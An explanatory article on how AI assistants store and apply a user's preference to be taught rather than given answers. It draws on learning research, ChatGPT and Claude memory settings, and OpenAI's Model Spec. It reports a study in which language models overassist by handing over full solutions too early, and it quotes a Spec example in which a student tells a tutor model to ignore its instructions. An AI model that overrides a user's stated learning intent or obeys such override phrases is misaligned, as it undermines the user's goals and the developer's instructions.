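# Should an AI assistant remember whether a user wants to learn or wants the answer?

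## What does it mean for an assistant to remember that someone wants to be taught?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. This can include facts, such as a name or a diet, and preferences about how the assistant helps. One is a learning-versus-answer preference, meaning whether the user wants help working something out or wants the result itself. People express it in phrases like "teach me" and "just answer". This preference is awkward to store because the same person may want both in a single day.

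Suppose a student in an introductory statistics course tells an assistant in September, "teach me, don't just give me the answer". The assistant saves this request in its memory, the information about a user that a system keeps from earlier conversations. In November she is at work and needs a spreadsheet formula within ten minutes. The request is still in memory in January, after the course has ended.

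The assistant can make two opposite mistakes. When she asks for a formula in November, it can apply her wish to be taught and ask what the formula should measure, leaving her without one when the ten minutes are up. Or it can infer from that request that she likes quick answers and, when she opens her problem set that evening, give her a solution she had meant to find herself. She will notice the first mistake at once and probably complain, but she may not notice the second until the exam, because a correct solution seems helpful.

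### Why the two wishes conflict

One of her September exercises asks for the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five waiting times: 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 minutes. A direct answer takes a couple of lines. The mean is 7, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of values, gives 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24.

To teach her, the assistant starts by asking how she would measure the spread. She subtracts the mean from each value, averages the differences and gets zero. The assistant asks whether that was a coincidence. She works out that the differences below the mean always cancel those above it, and suggests ignoring the minus signs, which gives an average distance of 1.6. That is also a valid measure, so the assistant can introduce squaring as another way to prevent the cancelling and let her finish the calculation. She gets the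 same 2.24, perhaps twenty minutes later.

The case for spending those twenty minutes depends on the difference between performance, which is what a person can do during practice, and learning, which is the lasting change that practice leaves behind. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) reviews experiments in which the two differ. In one, volunteers practised three movement patterns, either one at a time or in random order. The one-at-a-time group improved faster, but on a test ten days later that mixed the patterns, it appeared to have learned virtually nothing. The paper also describes a generation effect, in which producing an answer improves long-term memory more than being shown it. An assistant that supplies the 2.24 improves the student's problem sheet but takes away her chance to produce the number herself.

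Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding information the assistance dilemma, a name that goes back to Koedinger and Aleven in 2007. According to *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), giving information ensures accuracy and efficiency, while withholding it makes students generate their own solutions and draw on what they already know.

Useful effort of this kind is called productive struggle. In *Productive struggle in middle school mathematics classrooms*, Warshauer (2014) examined 186 episodes of struggle among sixth- and seventh-graders in Texas. She follows Hiebert and Grouws in defining struggle as effort "to figure something out that is not immediately apparent". The problem has to be hard but within the student's reach. A teacher who tells the student the answer lowers or removes the demand that made the effort worthwhile.

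*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a classroom test of the idea, in which 133 ninth-graders in Singapore learned about standard deviation. Some classes first spent forty minutes trying to invent a formula to find the most consistent of three football strikers from twenty years of goal counts. The teacher then compared their attempts and taught the standard method. Other classes got the explanation first and the problem afterwards. The groups that began with the problem produced about six solutions each, but none found the standard deviation. The next day, they still did better than the students taught first on conceptual questions and on a related topic nobody had taught them, and no worse at calculation. The study compared whole classes rather than randomly assigning individual students. A meta-analysis of 166 comparisons also found an average advantage of 0.36 standard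 deviations in understanding and transfer for starting with the problem, though Kapur is a proponent of the method and an author of both studies.

For a stored preference, the limits of the method matter more than the size of its effect. Kapur and Roll report no advantage for procedural fluency, such as calculating a mean, and they advise teachers to reserve the approach for three to five big ideas a semester. A blanket preference to be taught is therefore too broad even within the statistics course, because it suits learning the idea of spread much better than working out a fortieth square root.

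Learners also shouldn't be left to struggle indefinitely. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations work best after a learner has got stuck, and that confusion helps when the learner gets past it but does harm when it turns into frustration or boredom. A learner quoted in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) wanted the tutor to answer "because my brain couldn't get the grasp of it". Bjork and Bjork similarly caution that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it.

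Scaffolding is help meant to respect these limits, through hints and partial steps that let a learner do what they could not yet do alone. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the term for the support a tutor gave a child with a wooden pyramid puzzle. The tutor has to keep checking what the child can manage and adjust the help to match. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that the term includes fading, the withdrawal of help as the learner improves. Where the support never goes away, Pea speaks of distributed intelligence, in which person and tool do the job together and it may be pointless to ask whether the person could do it alone. That fairly describes the spreadsheet formula in November, since her employer doesn't care whether she could write it from memory.

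Assistants tend to give the answer unless someone asks them not to. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models decide whether to step in as a simulated student reasoned through problems. The models intervened in 90 percent of episodes, on average after less than a fifth of the student's reasoning. On a set of brain teasers, they stepped in earlier and more often than human volunteers, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints. The student was a small language model, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures may not hold for current assistants. The tendency still explains why a learner would ask to be taught, and why she would rather not have to repeat the request.

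### How the sentence reaches the next conversation

The September conversation does not change the model. Its parameters, the numbers that training fixed, are the same afterwards as before. What lasts is text: the system writes down a short statement and places it ahead of a later request. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, put this in symbols. The stored statements form a set M = {m₁, …, mₙ}, the new request is q, and the prompt p that the model receives is

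p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means joining one stretch of text to another. In the simplest design M is everything on file about the user. Other designs select first; OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes a system that looks for context relevant to the response. Selection moves part of the judgement to an earlier step. Some part of the system still has to decide whether an old sentence bears on a new request.

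For the statistics student, M contains "prefers to be taught" in September, November and January, and only q differs. Suppose that in November she is at work with ten minutes to spare and types "formula for the standard deviation of column B". The same words could come from a homework sheet, so they don't reveal her situation. If she mentions the deadline, the model has a clue. If she writes "just give me the formula", that is an override, meaning a request in the current conversation that sets a stored preference aside.

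An assistant can follow a preference fully, partly or not at all. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether models can choose correctly between ignoring a preference, letting it support the answer and letting it dominate. An assistant that ignores the September wish replies with only =STDEV.S(B2:B41). One that lets the wish support the answer gives the same formula and adds an optional sentence on why the S version, for samples, fits her data. One that lets the wish dominate asks her what a measure of spread should do. The last reply is over-personalization, the use of a stored fact or preference where it does not fit the present request.

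Developers do ask assistants to use judgement here. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ties it to people's deep interests and intentions. That standard rules out mechanically obeying a line in M, but it doesn't settle what to do in November, because the student's interest in learning statistics and her intention to be ready in ten minutes are both real.

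### Typed, saved or inferred

A preference can get into M in three ways. The student can type it into her custom instructions, a profile setting whose text the assistant receives in every conversation. She can ask the assistant during a conversation to remember it. Or the system can infer it from what she writes and save it unprompted.

ChatGPT saves far more memories that it infers than memories that users request. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT data and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 percent. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some requests worded differently, but hardly enough to change the overall pattern. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates were extracted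 automatically.

Most of these entries are faithful to what the user wrote. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each entry with the user's history, and it rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased and only 4 percent as unsupported. In one case that falls in between, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and the saved memory was "User likes Nirvana", which turns a request into a trait. Rewriting "teach me, don't just give me the answer" as "prefers to be taught" makes the same change, and most checkers would pass it as a fair paraphrase. But the paraphrase omits that the student said it in September, about statistics, because of an exam.

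*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states the problem with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be the original conversation, Z the compressed version that the system keeps, and A the answer to some later factual question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Compression can preserve what X reveals about A, or lose some of it, but it can never add to it. A good summary might lose nothing that matters. The trouble is that the system has to write Z before anyone knows the question. "Until when did she want this?" seems idle in September. By January it is the question that decides the case.

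How much context is lost depends on how the preference is recorded. A student who types an instruction uses her own words, and she could write "for my statistics course, until the December exam". But she writes it apart from any particular exercise, in a box that applies to everything, and if she leaves out the reason, there is no conversation in which to look it up. If she instead asks the assistant to save a preference during a conversation, the surrounding messages may mention the exercise and the exam, and those details are lost only when the system shortens her request. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats, so "prefers to be taught" can also remain after she deletes the chat that explained it.

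An inferred preference can lose the date, the reason and the task in the same way. It is also weaker because she never indicated that she wanted it to last beyond the current exercise. Automatically recording the date she spoke would help a little, but it wouldn't show when her preference ends.

### Three ways to be wrong

The note "prefers to be taught" may have been wrong from the day the system saved it. Perhaps she wanted to understand why statisticians square the distances but would gladly have left the arithmetic to the assistant, or perhaps she wanted to be taught only for one irritating exercise. Inferred preferences are most prone to this error because she had no chance to object to the wording.

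In November the sentence is still true, because she wants to learn statistics and will want to again that evening. The mistake is one of scope, the set of conversations, tasks or hours in which a stored preference applies. The assistant has applied a wish about coursework to a request from her job. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark devoted to this situation, in which a preference remains valid but the circumstances make it the wrong one to follow.

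By January the preference is stale, meaning that it was true when saved but no longer is. Limiting it to statistics, as the system should have done, would not have prevented this. She might now ask for a confidence interval and want only the number, because the exam that gave her a reason to work it out herself is over.

Each fault needs a different fix. She should correct or delete a preference that was never right, while the November preference should be kept but narrowed, and the January one should be deleted. These cases can look identical within a single conversation, because in each she may type "just give me the formula". If the assistant takes that request in November as a sign that she no longer wants to be taught, it discards a preference she still needs for the exam. If it takes the same request in January as a passing exception, it goes back to guiding questions the next time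 she asks, even though she has finished the course.

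## Where can the preference be stored today, and what wins when a new request contradicts it?

The statistics student wants guidance that covers one course and stops in December. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude has a setting that does exactly that. A mode she selects in a conversation applies only to that conversation, while text in her profile or in memory can stay long after the course ends.

The table compares the settings as OpenAI and Anthropic described them in 2026. In ChatGPT, a project groups related chats, a GPT is a custom version of the assistant, and a temporary chat creates no memories. ChatGPT Edu is the university edition, in which an administrator manages a shared workspace.

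| Setting | Who sets it | Where it applies | What ends it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode | The user | One regular conversation; not projects, GPTs or temporary chats | The user removes the Study label | The label in the message box |
| ChatGPT Study hours | A teenager or a linked parent | Eligible new chats during chosen hours | The chosen hours run out, or someone changes the schedule | The schedule, in settings |
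| Required study mode in ChatGPT Edu | An administrator | Regular conversations in the workspace; not projects or GPTs | The administrator lifts the requirement | No Study selector appears |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | The user | All chats | The user edits, deletes or disables the text | The full text |
| ChatGPT memory | The system, or the user on request | Chats where the system finds it relevant | Someone corrects or deletes it, or the system updates it | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some replies |
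| Claude profile preferences | The user | All conversations | The user edits the text | The full text |
| Claude project instructions | The user | Chats in one project | The user edits the text or leaves the project | The full text |
| Claude styles | The user | Replies written in the chosen style | The user switches style | The chosen style |
| Claude memory | The system, or the user on request | Chats and some delegated tasks; each project has its own memory | The user edits, deletes, pauses or resets it | Every saved topic |

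### Study mode lasts for one conversation

ChatGPT's study mode guides the user with questions and hints before giving answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the user selects it from a menu in an ordinary conversation. ChatGPT may then ask what the user already knows, where they got stuck or which step they would try next. In November, the student can keep her problem set in a chat with study mode on and ask for her spreadsheet formula in another chat with it off.

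But she has to select Study every time. If she forgets when she opens the problem set that evening, ChatGPT handles her exercise like any other question.

Even if ChatGPT remembers that she wants to be taught, she still has to select study mode herself. OpenAI gives only two reasons why the mode might already be on when she opens a chat: a schedule on a teenager's account, and a requirement in a university workspace. When memory is on, ChatGPT may use her learning goals, preferred explanation style and previously studied topics to adapt study mode to her. Her remembered wish to be taught can also change how it teaches her in that mode, and perhaps how it answers in ordinary chats.

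Study mode can also make both of the mistakes described earlier. *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (Axios, 2025) reports that when the mode launched in July 2025, ChatGPT responded to an outright request for the answer with a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. Users could still get the answer by turning the mode off at any point. OpenAI also warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and suggests that users who don't want one ask for hints or a quiz.

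OpenAI advises students to start by giving their level, topic, goal and any deadline or test date. One of its sample prompts begins by telling ChatGPT that the student has 20 minutes to review. The note "prefers to be taught" contains none of these details, and the mode works better when the student supplies them again.

A project would be the natural place for her statistics course, since it keeps the course's chats together and her job's chats out. But study mode doesn't work in projects, so she would have to ask for guidance explicitly.

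### Schedules and requirements

In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, an edition for users aged 13 to 17. It includes Study hours, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes as times when study mode is on by default. A teenager or a linked parent picks the days, a start time and an end time.

A schedule stores the learning-versus-answer preference as hours of the week, so ChatGPT doesn't have to infer from a request's wording whether it is homework. But the time of day only roughly predicts the task. If study hours run from four to seven, a new chat about a bus timetable at five starts in study mode, and one about an essay at nine doesn't. The schedule also affects only new chats, so a student who opened a conversation at half past three can keep getting direct answers in it all evening.

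Before this, OpenAI had let parents make study mode the default for every new chat a teenager started. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether that setting still exists. The study mode page describes Study hours as a replacement for it, while *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the two as separate settings, both off by default.

Suppose a father schedules study mode for weekday afternoons, and at five o'clock his daughter wants to convert a recipe from cups to grams. She can probably remove study mode for that one chat, though OpenAI's help pages don't confirm it. She can't change the schedule, because OpenAI prevents teenagers from changing settings that a linked parent manages, and it tells users to ask their parent or administrator to change managed settings. But OpenAI describes Study hours as a rule about how new chats start. Its general instructions for removing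 the Study label make no exception for teenagers, and it mentions a missing selector only for the university workspace.

She could get round the schedule anyway. It doesn't apply to her existing conversations, to GPTs or to projects, and she can unlink her account from her father's at any time, although OpenAI would notify him. Study hours therefore make guidance the default but don't stop her from getting answers.

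A university can go further by requiring study mode in an eligible ChatGPT Edu workspace. OpenAI then applies it automatically to regular conversations and hides the selector. If the statistics student used such an account for her job in November, she couldn't switch a regular conversation to ordinary help, even for ten minutes. Unless she knew that GPTs and projects are exempt, she would need another account. The administrator has good reason to want guided help for coursework, but the requirement applies to the account whether she is using it for coursework or her job.

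ChatGPT for Teens also has homework reminders, which point teenagers to study mode when they appear to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. The reminders address the mistake of giving students a solution they should have found themselves. They need no stored preference because they rely on a guess about the request, whether or not the student has ever asked to be taught. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* notes that teenagers can ignore the reminders, and recommends scheduling study mode for set hours after school.

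The same guide advises parents to turn off saved memories because a chatbot that remembers a child may encourage emotional attachment. A family that follows both recommendations keeps the preference for guidance in the schedule, where everyone can see it, but loses whatever ChatGPT would have remembered about how the teenager likes things explained.

Unlike most of these settings, parental controls have a built-in end. When OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older, it removes the controls and unlinks the accounts. The timing is unrelated to any course and can depend on an estimate of the user's age. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a revised age prediction may move an adult's account into the teenage edition until the user verifies their age. A nineteen-year-old could then get homework reminders because of a mistake about her age, regardless of what she had said about wanting to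 learn.

### Custom instructions and ChatGPT's memory

If the student types "teach me, don't just give me the answer" into her custom instructions, it applies immediately to all her chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. That is enough room to add "for my statistics course, until the December exam". But the setting has no field for an end date, so the sentence will still be there in January, and the model will have to infer from its wording that it no longer applies.

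If she turns the instruction off for November's deadline, the change may not affect a chat she has already started. OpenAI states in one place that changes apply at once to existing conversations, and in another that they affect only future ones, so starting a new chat would be safer. OpenAI also reports that it uses information about custom instructions to train models to adapt to them "without overdoing it", which suggests that a standing instruction can still influence replies where it doesn't belong.

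ChatGPT's older memory design keeps a list of saved memories, while the newer one maintains a broader summary and updates it continually. In the list, "prefers to be taught" remains until someone deletes it. With the summary, if a user has a statistics exam in December, the system might drop the preference in January, once her statistics questions stop, which would be good. It might equally drop it in November, a month before the exam, after a week of hurried questions from work. OpenAI tells users that memory can change as their context changes, but that leaves open when the system would drop this preference.

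If ChatGPT answers a student's request for a formula by asking what the formula should measure, a Sources view may appear below the reply and show that a saved memory or custom instruction contributed. She can correct the memory there, perhaps to "prefers to be taught in her statistics course", or mark the source as not relevant. The view may not list everything that shaped the reply, and the memory summary may also leave out details. If she finds nothing about teaching in the summary, she can't conclude that ChatGPT no longer stores the preference.

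Removing the preference in January takes more than one step. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to it but leaves the source in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the memory, the chat in which they first gave the information and any other source that repeats it. Turning Memory off isn't enough either, because if she turns it on again in the spring, ChatGPT may build new memories from the chats still in her history, including the one from September.

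For November, the cleanest exception is a temporary chat that she marks as unpersonalized. ChatGPT then uses neither her memories nor her custom instructions, so the September wish can't interfere with her request for the formula. The chat also doesn't create or update memories, so her hurried request won't be saved as a preference for quick answers. But she has to choose this setting before the conversation starts, because ChatGPT doesn't let her change it afterward. If she later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one that memory can draw on.

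### Claude's preferences, projects, styles and memory

Claude's project instructions make it easier to keep a preference only for the length of a course. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*, profile preferences apply to every conversation, while project instructions apply only to chats in that project. The student can create a statistics project, tell Claude there to guide her before giving answers, and ask about spreadsheets outside it. When the course ends and she stops using the project, the instruction no longer affects her chats, even if she never deletes it. This does require her to start each conversation in the right place.

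Claude's projects also have separate memories, so Claude doesn't carry what it remembers between the statistics project and her other work. ChatGPT has a comparable option, project-only memory, which prevents chats inside and outside a project from drawing on one another, but study mode isn't available there, as her course project showed.

Claude's styles control how it writes its replies. Anthropic's examples are "concise for quick answers, explanatory for learning", but even an explanatory reply can give her the 2.24 along with a good account of why statisticians square the distances. She then misses the generation effect, because she has read a solution without producing one. Someone who wants guiding questions would have to ask for them in a custom style or in project instructions.

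In August 2025, Anthropic added a Learning output style to its coding tool, Claude Code. In this style, Claude leaves small pieces of a program for the user to write. At release, the tool saved the chosen style in the project's settings, so a programmer could learn a new language in one project and have Claude write everything in another, without restating the preference each day.

Claude's general memory is now a set of topics that it saves during conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among what Claude saves. The student can read, edit or delete every topic, so she can check for a stored preference more reliably than with ChatGPT's summary. An edit applies to every conversation from then on.

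The previous version of the feature summarised conversations once a day, and deleting a conversation also deleted what the feature had learned from it. The current version saves immediately, so if a deadline changes in one conversation, the assistant knows about it in the next. But saved topics remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from. A student who deletes her September chats in January now has to remember that the preference is still stored and delete it separately.

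Anthropic also shares Claude's memory with Claude Cowork, a product for delegating whole tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's example, Cowork uses this memory to draft an update for a manager the way that manager likes updates written. Sharing is useful for a fact like this, but it is less clear how a wish to be taught should apply in a product meant to do the work for the user. If the student asks Cowork to prepare charts for a meeting, applying her September preference would defeat the point of delegating.

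Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing another assistant's memories into Claude and exporting Claude's own. If ChatGPT saved a note without its date and reason, the note would arrive in Claude without them, and Claude would have no access to the conversation that could explain it.

The student can make a one-off exception by pausing Claude's memory, which stops Claude from using old memories or adding new ones. She would have to turn it back on before the evening's problem set if she wanted Claude to recall her preference.

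Google's Gemini has the same features. In August 2025, Google introduced Guided Learning, a mode that works through a subject step by step with questions. That month it also began letting Gemini draw on past chats, with the setting on by default. Users could already save standing instructions. They can therefore choose help for the current task or leave a general statement for Gemini to interpret.

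### OpenAI's order of priority

When a request contradicts a stored preference, the model has to decide which to follow. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from developers (the companies or people who build applications on the model), then those from users. Guidelines come last, as defaults that the model may set aside because of context, including a user's history. Some material, such as quoted text and tool output, has no authority by default.

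The model first gathers every instruction that might apply. It then discards those that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are superseded by a later message at the same level, or appear to be mistakes. A later message can supersede an earlier one by contradicting it or by changing the context so that the earlier instruction becomes irrelevant. When it is unclear whether a user is asking a follow-up question or changing the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

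In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and to give hints rather than solutions. The student is asked to find the sides of a rectangular garden that has an area of 40 square metres and is 3 metres longer than it is wide. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the model suggests working through the problem together and asks how they might turn the description into an equation, without giving the answer of 5 metres by 8.

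The student's request for the answer loses here because a developer gave the instruction to teach. If she had given that instruction herself earlier in the conversation, both instructions would have had user authority and her later one would have won. The outcome depends on who asked for the teaching, not on whether she would benefit from solving the problem herself.

The rank of a stored preference therefore matters, but the Spec's levels don't correspond neatly to product settings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model, and that custom instructions and memory are product features around it. The student writes her custom instructions herself, so they are most naturally read as having user authority. On that reading, a new request to "just give me the formula" would override them.

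The authority of a saved memory is less clear. If the product includes it in a user message, it could look like an instruction from the user. If a search tool returns it, it has no authority of its own, and the model should treat it as information. It seems right to treat an inferred note like "prefers to be taught" as information too, since the user never gave it as a standing instruction.

Study mode may rank higher than either. Axios reported at the launch that OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should behave in the mode, and OpenAI says it sometimes takes the developer's role in its own products. If it takes that role in study mode, a student who asks for the answer there is in the same position as the ninth-grader with the garden. She can still get the answer by switching the mode off, unless her university has removed that option.

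OpenAI does set one firm limit for its consumer products: personalization must not override any principle above the level of a guideline. A stored preference can still have considerable influence. To show why models need defaults, OpenAI gives the example of a request for code, where the model must choose between a detailed explanation and a program that simply runs. A preference for learning or for answers can reasonably influence that choice. It can't override truthfulness, which OpenAI places at the user level, where only an explicit instruction can change it. A remembered wish to be taught might justify holding back the 2.24 for a few minutes, but not telling the student that a wrong answer was right so that she could discover the error.

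OpenAI announced its Under-18 Principles, for users aged 13 to 17, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and it counts them among the hard rules that users and developers can't override. In presenting ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI connects these principles with risks such as self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It presents homework help separately, as product features that guide a teenager towards the steps. On that account, a fifteen-year-old who insists on an answer to an algebra problem encounters a reminder or a mode rather than a prohibition.

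### What the rules settle in November

If the student types "just give me the formula" in an ordinary chat, the Model Spec implies that the model should give her =STDEV.S(B2:B41) and skip the questions, because her request is later than her September wish and contradicts it.

The bare request "formula for the standard deviation of column B" doesn't contradict a stored preference. OpenAI asks the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to avoid unnecessary clarifying questions. When the intent is unclear, the model should offer a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions or asking for clarification where appropriate. A good guess is easy here, because the model can give the formula and mention that it assumes the column holds a sample. If the user is at work, she meets her deadline. If she is studying, she has lost little, because the formula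 doesn't reveal why the calculation works.

The guess is much harder when she pastes in the five waiting times that evening and asks for their standard deviation. The robust answer is 2.24, the number she had meant to find. A guiding question is the safer guess if she is practising, but it would irritate her if she only wants to check her work.

The rule about later messages doesn't help with this, because stored statements always come before the new request in the prompt. If the model follows the order of messages literally, a current request for an answer always overrides a remembered wish to be taught. The assistant would then give her the formula she needs at work, but it would also solve her homework, because her evening request also comes after what she said in September.

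The September wish can still count as evidence of what she wants. OpenAI allows the model to consider a user's long-term goals, as long as it doesn't pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor imply. The model may also push back politely when a request seems to conflict with the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision. An assistant could therefore remind her once that she had wanted to work these exercises out, and give the solution if she asks again. The Spec doesn't address whether her earlier wish deserves more weight than a single reminder, which depends on which of her choices should bind her.

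Claude's constitution accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

This standard handles the student's day better than a rule based on the order of her messages. At work, she would endorse relying on Claude for a formula, even after thinking it over. In the evening, she probably wouldn't endorse being given the solution to an exercise she had set aside for practice. The standard therefore treats the two requests differently, even though both ask for a result and both came after her September wish.

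To apply the standard, however, Claude has to know which situation she is in and decide how far her stated desire to improve extends. She expressed it in September, about statistics, and the passage doesn't specify whether it still counts in January or covers a spreadsheet that happens to involve a standard deviation. If Claude knows only that she "prefers to be taught", it could mistake an ordinary request from work for unwelcome dependence.

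OpenAI likewise acknowledges that the assistant can use only what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The company lists tracking intent over time among the skills that explicit rules may not capture. It also cautions that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a student who writes "just give me the formula" may not get the response the Spec clearly calls for.

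In the Model Spec, OpenAI requires any agreement that lets the assistant act on a user's behalf to include a timer, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new one. A student who authorises ChatGPT to book a trip should therefore have a time limit on that permission. But OpenAI's description of custom instructions and memory doesn't mention asking her for a similar limit when she writes "teach me".

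## What happens to learners who choose between help and practice one moment at a time?

If the assistant stores nothing, the statistics student has to ask for guidance again whenever she wants it. In practice, she chooses between guidance and the answer each time an exercise gets hard, which is when the answer is most tempting. She may face that choice several times an evening, on most evenings until December.

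### Twelve weeks with a help button

For the longest experiment on such choices, reported in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 members of chess clubs. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the players had trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or younger. Their coaches reminded them to practise, and the researchers offered $10 each plus bonuses of up to $150.

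The players trained on a custom app against a chess engine set to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the app, describes the help it gave. When a position held an important opportunity, an alert told the player that an optimal move existed, without naming it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone got these alerts, and one randomly chosen group also got a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

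Players who could press a button to see the best move whenever they liked improved by 30 percent over twelve weeks, while players without the button improved by 64 percent, as Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton. During training, the group with the button had looked stronger because of this help, and the others caught up only gradually.

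At first, players with the button pressed it about five times a game. By the twelfth week they were pressing it about eleven times, or once every three to four moves. They also played 24 percent fewer training games than the other group, and many said that pressing the button took away their sense of accomplishment. They lost practice in two ways, by thinking less in each game and by playing fewer games. The overall figures don't show how much each contributed.

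Players' learning suffered from asking for help with positions that were hard but within their reach, which is also where Warshauer locates productive struggle. Asking about trivial positions, or ones far beyond them, made little difference. This is another reason against applying a user's wish to be taught to every question.

Advanced players over-relied on the button, as beginners did. More motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, also learned less with the button than without it, but the difference was much smaller.

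Some players understood that the button would not help them in the long run. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked the button group what kind of training they would choose in future, the most common choice was "no tips", at 40 percent. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation, and says that it is an interpretation. It seems reasonable, but the choice was hypothetical. "No tips" would also have removed the alerts as well as the button, so some players may just have found tips annoying.

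The two groups in the experiment differed in the kind of help they could get as well as in whether they controlled it, though the experiment is often described as a comparison of control alone. Only the button showed a player the best move before they had to find it. A button that gave hints might have been just as popular and done much less damage. The group that did better also got help, and both groups improved more than players who hadn't taken part, so the results favour well-timed alerts over an assistant that simply refuses.

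Learners can also choose the wrong moment to seek help after an attempt. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform. The players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. The study was observational, so the players who sought feedback after successes may have differed in other ways.

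### Small costs and long sessions

Pressing the chess button was free, but Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 adults put six objects in order using logical clues, first alone, then for twenty minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help showed where one object belonged and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. A point was worth 15 cents, so the two prices differed by about a cent.

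People paying the lower price asked for help 6.7 times on average, and those paying the higher price 3.3 times. If a cent can halve the number of requests, having to type an extra sentence might too. But the evidence is thin, because the difference passes only a lenient statistical test, as does the finding that the low-price group improved less than people who had no help available.

Once the researchers allowed for starting ability and independent effort, the number of times people asked for help didn't predict who improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked improved more. A student who works on the five waiting times for ten minutes and then asks for the answer is in a different position from one who asks at once, even if they type the same words.

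Students who start a session intending to learn may not keep to that intention. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) studied 112 ninth-graders in Germany who used a chatbot to prepare for a maths assessment. Beforehand, the students indicated whether they wanted to understand concepts, learn procedures, solve particular problems or finish as soon as possible. The help they then requested matched these goals 32.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent expected by chance. As the session went on, students asked for fewer explanations and methods and for more answers and checks. Those who shifted in the opposite direction did better on the test that followed, after accounting for their earlier scores.

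Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of a student who asks to be taught and is then free to ignore that request. Within half an hour, the students' stated goals had no visible influence. That could be a reason to have the assistant remember them. It could also mean that the goals weren't worth remembering, since teenagers filling in a form during a maths lesson may not have thought hard about them. Some departures from the goals may also have been sensible. The researchers grouped requests to check an answer with requests for one, and a student who has just finished a problem has good reason to want it checked.

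### What an answer does to the next problem

Getting one answer may also make a learner quicker to give up on the next problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

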